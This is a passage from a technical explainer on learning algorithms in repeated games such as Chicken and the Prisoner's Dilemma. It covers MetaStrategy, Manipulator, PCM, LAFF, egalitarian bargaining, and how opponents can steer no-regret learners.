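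### Leading, following and falling back

Powers and Shoham published MetaStrategy in 2004 to meet their own three criteria. The algorithm is given the payoff table. It tries to lead the opponent, follows if that fails, and uses the maximin strategy as a fallback.

1. The agent starts with a bully strategy, committing to the mixed strategy that earns it the most if the opponent plays a best response. In Chicken, it always dares. In the game where the row player teaches the column player to choose Right, it plays Up slightly more than a third of the time. Right is then still the column player's best response, and the row player averages almost 3.67, compared with 3 if it always played Up.
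2. After a set number of rounds, the agent begins to check its recent average. If bullying earns clearly less than it should, the agent switches with some probability in each round to a best response to the opponent's past moves. The randomness helps two copies in Chicken, who would otherwise both dare and earn 0. Once one of them gives way, the other can go on daring.
3. At the end of the trial period, the agent compares the opponent's moves at the beginning and the end. If their frequencies are similar, it treats the opponent as stationary and plays a best response to them. Otherwise, it keeps bullying if that has worked, and if not, it plays a best response to the opponent's recent moves, updated every round.
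4. For the rest of the game, the agent regularly checks its average payoff, leaving out an initial period. If the average is below *v* − ε₀, the agent plays its maximin strategy for a fixed number of rounds and then checks again. If not, it plays the strategy it selected in step 3.

The margin ε₀ in this override rule lets the agent resume its chosen strategy. Against the worst opponent, maximin play earns only *v* per round, so it can raise a low average toward *v* but never to *v*. Suppose *v* is 1, the margin is 0.05, and the agent has averaged 0.9 over 1,000 rounds. Its total is 100 points short, and if the maximin strategy earns exactly 1 per round, the agent needs another 1,000 rounds to raise its average to 0.95.

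MetaStrategy considers only leading strategies that don't depend on the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the opponent's best response to any of these is to defect, so MetaStrategy defects too. Two copies playing each other earn 1 each, and MetaStrategy also earns about 1 against tit-for-tat.

Powers and Shoham corrected this in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* with an algorithm called Manipulator. It replaces the bully strategy with a version of Godfather, a strategy Michael Littman and Peter Stone introduced in 2001. Godfather picks a target outcome that gives both players more than their maximin values, and plays its own part in it. If the opponent deviates, Godfather plays the punishing strategy until the opponent returns to its part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with mutual cooperation as the target, this is tit-for-tat. Manipulator's version can mix its actions,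 and chooses a target for which one round of punishment is enough to make deviating unprofitable.

Manipulator also learns best responses to opponents whose moves depend on the last *k* rounds. It records what the opponent does after each possible sequence of *k* rounds and looks for the cycle of its own actions that would earn the most. It can therefore learn that cooperating with tit-for-tat earns more than defecting, and it keeps the same maximin fallback.

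In 2007, Powers and colleagues extended the approach to more than two players. Their algorithm PCM(S) first signals by playing one action for a fixed number of rounds and then another for the same number. Copies of the algorithm recognise the pattern and agree on a sequence of joint moves that maximises their total payoff while giving each at least its maximin value. They then monitor each other's payoffs. An agent that finds no cooperative partner plays its maximin strategy. A variant, PCM(A), can also learn best responses to opponents with a short memory. TPCM(A), for two players only, starts by trying to teach the opponent with Godfather. In 2010, *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* described PCM(A) as the only known algorithm to meet all three criteria against opponents with limited memory in every repeated game.

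Jacob Crandall's S++ (2014) uses a similar mix of leading, following and maximin strategies, but chooses among them with an aspiration level. This level starts high and gradually moves towards the payoff S++ actually receives. S++ keeps a strategy that meets the level and tends to switch if the payoff is too low. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall and colleagues had people play repeated games with S++ and with S#, a version that can exchange messages with its partner. S++ did not reliably establish cooperation with people. With messages, S# cooperated with people about as well as people cooperated with each other, so being able to explain an offer may matter as much as the strategy behind it.

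### The GAMUT tournaments

Powers and Shoham tested MetaStrategy on games from GAMUT, a program that generates random games from 34 basic classes in the research literature. The tournament had eleven players: MetaStrategy, six other learning algorithms, two bully strategies, a fixed maximin strategy and a random stationary strategy. Each played every other player and a copy of itself for 200,000 rounds, and the researchers scored only the last 20,000.

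All the learners did about equally well against the four fixed strategies, while the fixed strategies, including maximin, earned little. MetaStrategy had the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. The mixed bully strategy did better against MetaStrategy, which always gives way to it in games like Chicken. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learning algorithm that sometimes found outcomes with high total payoffs that MetaStrategy doesn't consider.

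Manipulator did better than MetaStrategy in a later tournament with the same number of rounds. It had the highest payoff in self-play and the best average in nearly every class of game. Godfather on its own earned more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, partly because it waits longer for the opponent to give in. Manipulator did less well in adversarial games such as Matching Pennies, where no agreement would benefit both players.

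In 2007, Powers and colleagues reported each algorithm's average payoff in self-play, again over the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds. The table shows some of these averages, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Algorithm | Two players | Three players | Four players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PCM(S)** | 0.496 | 0.675 | 0.559 |
| **Local Q-learning** | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.340 |
| **Smooth fictitious play** | 0.118 | 0.254 | 0.027 |
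| **Maximin strategy** | 0.103 | 0.111 | 0.023 |

The maximin strategy came last in every column. With two players, it earned 0.393 less per round than PCM(S), about a fifth of the whole payoff scale. Local Q-learning, which has no built-in way to recognise a copy of itself, still earned almost four times as much as maximin. All copies of PCM(S) shared a signal and a coordination procedure, so its score shows what agents can gain if their designers prepare them to cooperate, but is weaker evidence of how they would do with unfamiliar agents.

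In three-player games against two copies of another algorithm, PCM(S) often had to fall back on its maximin strategy and did less well. Powers and colleagues then replaced the fallback with GIGA, a low-regret algorithm with the same long-run guarantee for a single agent. This change brought moderate gains and rarely lowered PCM(S)'s payoff.

### What the trials cost in practice

The tournament scores exclude the first 180,000 rounds, so they don't show what an agent loses while learning. Powers and colleagues checked whether PCM(S) needs such a long game. In four-player games, its average over the last tenth of the rounds was 0.259 in games of 5,000 rounds and 0.272 in games of 200,000. It had therefore done most of its learning within 4,500 rounds, although these averages also exclude what it lost during that time.

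The formal guarantees take much longer to apply. PCM(S) has to distinguish its copies from stationary opponents. For two players with two actions each, an accuracy of 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, the proof uses about 1,476 rounds for each half of the signal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent spends one half cooperating whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who always defects, it loses about 1,476 points this way, and it needs about 147,600 rounds in total before that loss lowers its average by at most 0.01.

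The number of rounds before MetaStrategy's guarantee applies is proportional to (*b*/ε)³/δ, where *b* is the range of the payoffs, ε is the permitted shortfall and δ is the probability of failure. With *b* = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is 6.4 million times a constant that Powers and Shoham don't give. An agent that always plays a maximin strategy needs at most about 3,700 rounds to come within 0.1 of the maximin value with the same probability of failure. Halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by eight for MetaStrategy and by four for the maximin player.

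Manipulator's training period also grows exponentially with the opponent's memory. If the agent has two actions and the opponent remembers ten rounds, the opponent can react differently to each of 1,024 sequences of the agent's moves, and may cooperate after only one of them. If the opponent's behaviour also depends on its own past moves, the training period is inversely proportional to the probability of its least likely action, so an action it takes only 1% of the time makes the period a hundred times longer.

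These drawbacks come mostly from trying to recognise many kinds of opponents in any game, and a designer who knows the game can often use a much simpler agent. The agent that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma until the first defection needs no training period, and its total is never more than one point below the guarantee, even in a game of ten rounds. But it can't learn to exploit an opponent who always cooperates, and it can't restore cooperation after a mistake.

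## Does the guarantee protect an agent from an unfair deal?

The guarantee does not protect an agent from an unfair deal. It sets a minimum for the agent's payoff, but it does not determine how the players divide what they can gain together. In Chicken, a safe agent may average 1 per round while its opponent averages almost 4, although they could have averaged 2.5 each by taking turns.

### Bullying a safe agent

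Powers and colleagues use Chicken to show the problem. Suppose the opponent dares in every round. The agent earns 1 when it yields and 0 when it dares, so its average equals the fraction of rounds in which it yields. To average at least 0.95, it has to yield in at least 95% of the rounds. The opponent earns 4 in each of these, so it averages at least 3.8. The agent could refuse to yield, but then both would get 0, which is below the agent's guarantee.

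The agent can resist for a while, because a long-run guarantee allows some bad rounds. If it dares back for 1,000 rounds and then gives way, it still averages 0.99 over 100,000 rounds. But the opponent averages 3.96 over the same period, and an opponent who knows about the guarantee can infer that the agent must eventually give way.

This creates a difficulty for designers who choose their algorithms with each other in mind. In 2004, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that two learning algorithms should form a learning equilibrium, in which neither designer gains by switching to another algorithm. Powers and colleagues point out that two safe algorithms can't form one in Chicken. If both algorithms secure at least 0.95 against every opponent, either designer could get at least 3.8 by switching to an agent that always dares. In equilibrium, each would therefore have to get at least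 3.8, or 7.6 together, but the two payoffs in any cell of the table add up to at most 5.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting both protects an agent and punishes its opponent. Two agents that cooperate until the first defection, and defect from then on, are therefore best responses to each other in the infinitely repeated game, and both secure the maximin value. In Chicken, an agent can't protect itself and punish its opponent at the same time, because it protects itself by yielding and punishes by daring.

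To the objection that their agents can be exploited, Powers and colleagues reply that an opponent who knows the algorithm may do well against it, but this need not hurt the agent. If the players can cooperate, the opponent has a reason to coordinate on a good joint outcome, and in more adversarial games the agent still gets its maximin value. The first point holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an opponent who knows that defection ends cooperation will want to cooperate. The second holds in zero-sum games, where an agent that gets its maximin value also limits the opponent to the opponent's maximin value. Neither point helps much in Chicken, where the opponent coordinates with the agent and the outcome is Pareto efficient, but the agent gets no more than it could have guaranteed alone.

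### Many possible bargains

The folk theorem shows that the maximin values determine little about the players' payoffs. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can reach it by dividing their rounds among the cells of the payoff table. With two players, every feasible pair that gives each player more than their own maximin value is the result of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game with long-run averages.

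The proof uses threats. The players follow a fixed cycle of moves that produces the chosen averages. If one deviates, the other switches to its punishing strategy forever. The deviator may gain in one round, but this does not affect its long-run average. After that round, it earns at most its maximin value per round, which is less than it would have earned by following the cycle, so neither player wants to deviate. No equilibrium can give a player less than its maximin value.

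In Chicken, the players can take turns daring and average 2.5 each. They can also follow a cycle in which the row player dares alone in 99 rounds and the column player dares alone in one, which gives them 3.97 and 1.03. Both cycles are Pareto-efficient equilibria. The maximin values exclude any deal that gives a player less than 1, but they allow almost every way of dividing the remaining 3 points.

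An equilibrium strategy of this kind is not necessarily safe. A player who enforces turn-taking in Chicken by threatening to dare forever will average 0 against an opponent who never gives way.

### The egalitarian bargaining solution

The players need another principle to choose among these deals. One candidate is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In Chicken, it selects taking turns, which gives each player a gain of 1.5, because every other deal gives at least one of them less. If several deals tie, it selects the one with the largest gain for the player who gains more.

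Tossou and colleagues favour this solution partly because every repeated game has exactly one pair of egalitarian payoffs. Removing options that the players would not have chosen doesn't change these payoffs, and a player whose options improve never ends up worse off. They illustrate the solution with this game.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| **D** | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

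Both players can guarantee 0.3 by choosing D, and D is also the equilibrium action. If both always choose C, they get 0.8 each. They do even better by taking turns choosing D while the other chooses C. Let *w* be the fraction of rounds in which the row player chooses D and the column player C. Their averages are equal when

$$1.8w + 0.1(1-w) = 1.8(1-w).$$

This gives *w* = 17/35, or about 0.49, and an average of about 0.926 for each player. (Tossou and colleagues print 23/25, or 0.92.) No other deal gives both players a larger gain. An egalitarian deal never needs more than two cells of the table, so a program can find it by checking every pair of cells.

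The same game shows why it isn't enough to maximise the total payoff. The total is highest, at 1.9, when the row player always chooses C and the column player always chooses D, but the row player then gets only 0.1. Copies of PCM(S) maximise the total while giving each player at least its maximin value. In this game, the row player therefore chooses D while the column player chooses C in 2 out of every 17 rounds, which raises the row player's average to exactly its maximin value, 0.3. The column player averages 1.59 and gets the entire gain from cooperating.

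The egalitarian solution has weaknesses too. It compares the players' gains directly, so it depends on the units used to measure each player's payoffs. If we double all the column player's payoffs in Chicken, equal gains require the row player to dare alone in two-thirds of the rounds. In the original units, the row player then gets 3 and the column player 2. The solution also starts from the maximin values, so a player's share can fall because its opponent has a very harmful action, even one the opponent would never want to use.

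### Learning a fair deal

Two agents that don't know the payoffs must learn the egalitarian deal. Tossou and colleagues designed an algorithm for this that uses optimistic payoff estimates, as their safe maximin algorithm does. They define regret as the larger of the two players' total shortfalls from their egalitarian payoffs. With high probability, the algorithm's regret over *T* rounds is at most of order *T*^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order *T*^(2/3) in some game, so theirs is close to the best possible.

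Learning a fair deal is harder than securing the maximin value, where regret grows only as √*T*, because a tiny change in one payoff can greatly change the deal. Suppose the first player gets 1/2 in every cell, so it can't gain anything. The egalitarian deal then picks the cell that is best for the second player, who gets 1. Now suppose a different cell gives both players 1/2 + ε instead of 1/2, for a very small ε. If the second player's maximin value is 1/2, the deal moves to that cell, and the second player's payoff falls from 1 to just over 1/2.

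The players need about 1/ε² tries to detect a difference of ε. If ε is *T*^(−1/3), this takes about *T*^(2/3) rounds, and the second player loses about 1/2 in each of them if there is no difference. If the players don't test and there is a difference, the first player loses ε in every round, which also adds up to *T*^(2/3).

The constants are also large. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and two actions per player, the main term in the upper bound is about 0.46 per round after a million rounds and 0.05 after a billion.

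The algorithm also has to be told in advance whether it is playing a copy of itself. It aims for the egalitarian deal with a copy and only for the maximin value with anyone else. Two cooperative agents can therefore use the egalitarian solution to settle on a deal, but the algorithm has no strategy for resisting an opponent who insists on more.

### An agent that refuses unfair deals

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) introduces LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), an agent designed to discourage such opponents. LAFF is given the payoff table and is designed to do well against three classes of opponents. Bounded-memory opponents follow a fixed rule that depends only on the last *K* rounds. Followers learn a best response once LAFF has settled on a fixed rule, if that response gives them a high enough payoff. Adversarial opponents may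 do anything.

DiGiovanni and Tewari use different benchmarks for different opponents, because a single benchmark would be too low for some and impossible to reach against others. The payoffs in their version of Chicken are one quarter of those used here, so the table below multiplies their values by four.

| Opponent | Benchmark for the agent | Example in Chicken | Benchmark in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
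| **Bounded memory** | Payoff of the best response | Copies the agent's last move | 2.5 |
| **Follower who accepts any enforceable deal** | Highest payoff the agent can enforce | Fictitious play | 4 |
| **Follower who insists on a fair share** | Agent's share of the enforceable egalitarian deal | Another copy of LAFF | 2.5 |
| **Adversarial** | Maximin value | Unpredictable moves | 1 |

A deal is enforceable if the agent can make deviating unprofitable by punishing the opponent for *K* rounds. Let *u*₂ be the opponent's average payoff under the deal, *v*₂ its maximin value and *r* the most it can gain in one round by deviating. The condition is

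$$K u_2 \ge K v_2 + r + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is a small positive margin. The left side is what the opponent earns in *K* rounds by keeping to the deal. The right side is what it earns from one deviation and *K* rounds of punishment, plus the margin.

For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, *u*₂ is 3, *v*₂ is 1 and *r* is 4 − 3 = 1. The condition becomes 2*K* ≥ 1 + ε, so one round of punishment is enough for any margin ε up to 1. An opponent who defects once and then accepts the punishment earns 4 + 1 = 5 over two rounds, less than the 6 from cooperating. If mutual cooperation paid only 1.5 and defecting against a cooperator paid 2.5, the agent would need three rounds of punishment. But longer memories make learning harder. With two actions per player, LAFF's model of the game has 64 states for *K* = 1 and 16,384 for *K* = 3.

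In Chicken, taking turns needs no punishment; the agent only has to keep playing its own part, because an opponent that deviates earns less in that round. The opponent gets 0 instead of 1 if it dares when it should yield, and 2 instead of 4 if it yields when it should dare.

LAFF chooses among four sub-strategies. The follower uses Q-learning to find a best response. The bully leader plays its part in the enforceable deal that is best for the agent, and the egalitarian leader does the same for the egalitarian deal. Both leaders punish deviations if necessary. The fourth sub-strategy is the maximin strategy. LAFF starts with the highest target and tries the sub-strategies in a fixed order, returning to the follower each time it lowers the target. It moves on when its average payoff is below the current target by more than an allowance for bad luck and learning, which shrinks over time.

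A bully could exploit two of LAFF's sub-strategies, following and playing maximin, so LAFF adds a test to each. While following, it checks whether its own average payoff is clearly below a fairness threshold. While playing maximin, it checks whether the opponent's average payoff is clearly above the opponent's egalitarian share. If either test detects exploitation, LAFF plays the egalitarian leader instead of that sub-strategy.

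Suppose the opponent in Chicken always dares and LAFF's threshold is its egalitarian payoff of 2.5. The follower soon learns to yield, but this earns only 1, so the test detects exploitation. LAFF then eventually dares in half the rounds and yields in the other half, whatever the opponent does. The opponent now averages 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 2.5 it would get by taking turns. This can deter a bully, but if the opponent keeps daring anyway, LAFF averages only 0.5, half its maximin value.

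DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret grows as *T*^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, against all three classes. The result excludes some opponents, including adversarial ones who would earn more than their egalitarian share against the maximin strategy. They also prove that LAFF is non-exploitable. If a bounded-memory opponent keeps LAFF's payoff clearly below its fairness threshold, and would profit from doing so against a maximin player, the opponent's long-run average payoff against LAFF can't exceed the opponent's egalitarian share. This guarantee requires an enforceable egalitarian deal and a long game.

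In their experiments, eight algorithms played each other in 11 games with payoffs between 0 and 1. Each game had 50 trials of 200,000 rounds. The table shows what a bully earned as player 1 against some of these algorithms.

| Player 2 | Bully's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| **S++** | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| **Manipulator** | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| **LAFF** | 0.61 | 0.49 |
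| **Another bully** | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Against the bully, LAFF earned less than the algorithms that gave way did. Its refusal to give way helps only if it influences which algorithm the other side chooses. Among these eight algorithms, the best choice against LAFF was another copy of LAFF, so LAFF was in a learning equilibrium with itself. The two copies averaged 0.77 and 0.74. But a bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, so two designers who both hope to be the bully could each end up with less than 0.5.

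DiGiovanni and Tewari also simulated a population in which algorithms with higher scores became more common. An algorithm's score was the lower of its averages in the two player roles, which favours algorithms that treat both roles fairly. On average over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population.

In three games, LAFF's regret against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, possibly because its tests need longer games or better settings. LAFF also punishes opponents whose behaviour gives it less than its threshold, even if they don't benefit from that behaviour. And a fixed threshold can prevent cooperation with an agent that has a different but reasonable idea of fairness.

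### Steering learners that have no regret

An agent with low external regret has a stronger guarantee than the maximin value, but an opponent can still take most of the gains. The opponent's Stackelberg value is the most it can average by committing to a mixed strategy while the agent plays a best response. In Chicken, this is 4, which the opponent gets by always daring. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any low-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The opponent keeps playing roughly the same mixed strategy, and the learner eventually responds as the opponent wants.

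In some games, the opponent can do even better by changing its behaviour during the game. The table below shows a game adapted from Deng and colleagues, in which the agent chooses the row.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.01, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | −1, −2 | 1, −2 |
| **C** | 0, −2 | 0, 2 |

The opponent would like to play Y while the agent chooses C. But if the opponent commits to playing Y more than half the time, the agent's best response is B, and the opponent loses 2. The opponent's Stackelberg value is therefore only 0.

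Suppose instead that the opponent plays X for 500 rounds and then Y for 500 rounds, and that the agent always chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. In the first half, the agent chooses A and earns about 5 points, while B would have lost 500. After the opponent switches to Y, A's total falls below C's within about five rounds, and B's total takes the whole second half to recover from −500. The agent therefore chooses C for almost all of the second half, and the opponent earns about 990 points, or 0.99 per round.

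The agent earns a total of about 0. Its maximin value is 0, and playing any single action for the whole game would have earned no more than 0, so it has met both standards. It could have earned 505 points by playing A in the first half and B in the second.

Multiplicative weights and Exp3 behave similarly in long games, because they rarely choose an action whose total is far below the highest total. Deng and colleagues call such learners mean-based, and in their proof they replace 0.01 with a small number chosen for each learner.

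An opponent can exploit a learning agent even more in an auction. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer whose valuation changes randomly. If the valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 0.5, which earns the seller 0.25 per round and leaves the buyer an average profit of 0.125. But if the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm, the seller can collect almost 0.5 per round, the item's entire average value to the buyer, which leaves the buyer with a profit near its maximin value of 0. The seller first gives the item away free to attract high bids, then charges high prices while those bids still have a good average payoff. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several such buyers.

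The seller's scheme depends on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth to it. If the buyer never overbids and the auction gives it no reason to, the seller can still earn more than with the best fixed price by lowering its minimum price over time, but it can't always capture the item's full value to the buyer. Braverman and colleagues also describe a low-regret algorithm that a buyer can use to stop the seller from earning more than with the best fixed price.

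Low swap regret protects a learner more generally. It means that the agent could not have earned much more by replacing one action with another in every round where it used the first. In the game above, the agent would have earned about 495 points more by replacing C with B, so its swap regret is high. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent's long-run average payoff can't exceed its Stackelberg value if the learner has low swap regret. The same limit applies to any low-regret learner with only two actions. Collina and Schneider show in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Repeated Games* that multiplicative weights and related algorithms are Pareto-dominated, meaning that for some learner payoffs, another algorithm earns at least as much against every type of strategic opponent and more against some.

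But low swap regret doesn't stop bullying, because the opponent can still get its Stackelberg value. In Chicken, the agent still learns to yield to an opponent who always dares. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every game where all equilibria involve randomising, at least one of two learners with low swap regret would gain by committing to a strategy. Chicken has equilibria without randomising, but the conclusion is the same there, because each player would gain by committing to Dare unless it already averaged 4, and the two players can't both average 4.

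Steering is much less profitable in zero-sum games. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) explains that the opponent's total can exceed the value of the game by at most the learner's regret, which becomes negligible per round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, show how an opponent in Matching Pennies can exploit the learner's delay by alternating between heads and tails. Before every odd round, the opponent has played both sides equally often, so the learner chooses each side with probability 1/2 and neither player gains on average. In every even round, the learner leans slightly towards the move that would have won the previous round, and the opponent gains because it has switched sides. If the learner uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate suited to 10,000 rounds, the opponent wins about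 59 coins in total, or 0.006 per round.

In general-sum games, the opponent may struggle to work out how best to steer the agent. If it doesn't know the agent's payoffs, it first has to learn which commitment works. Brown and colleagues describe a class of games where this takes a reasonable number of rounds against a learner with low swap regret, but exponentially many against a mean-based learner. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, consider an opponent who knows both players' payoffs and exactly how a mean-based learner works. They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a plan whose average payoff is within some fixed distance of the best possible, even if the opponent can randomise in every round. But this result concerns the hardest games. In Chicken, the opponent's best long-run plan against any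 low-regret learner is to dare in every round.
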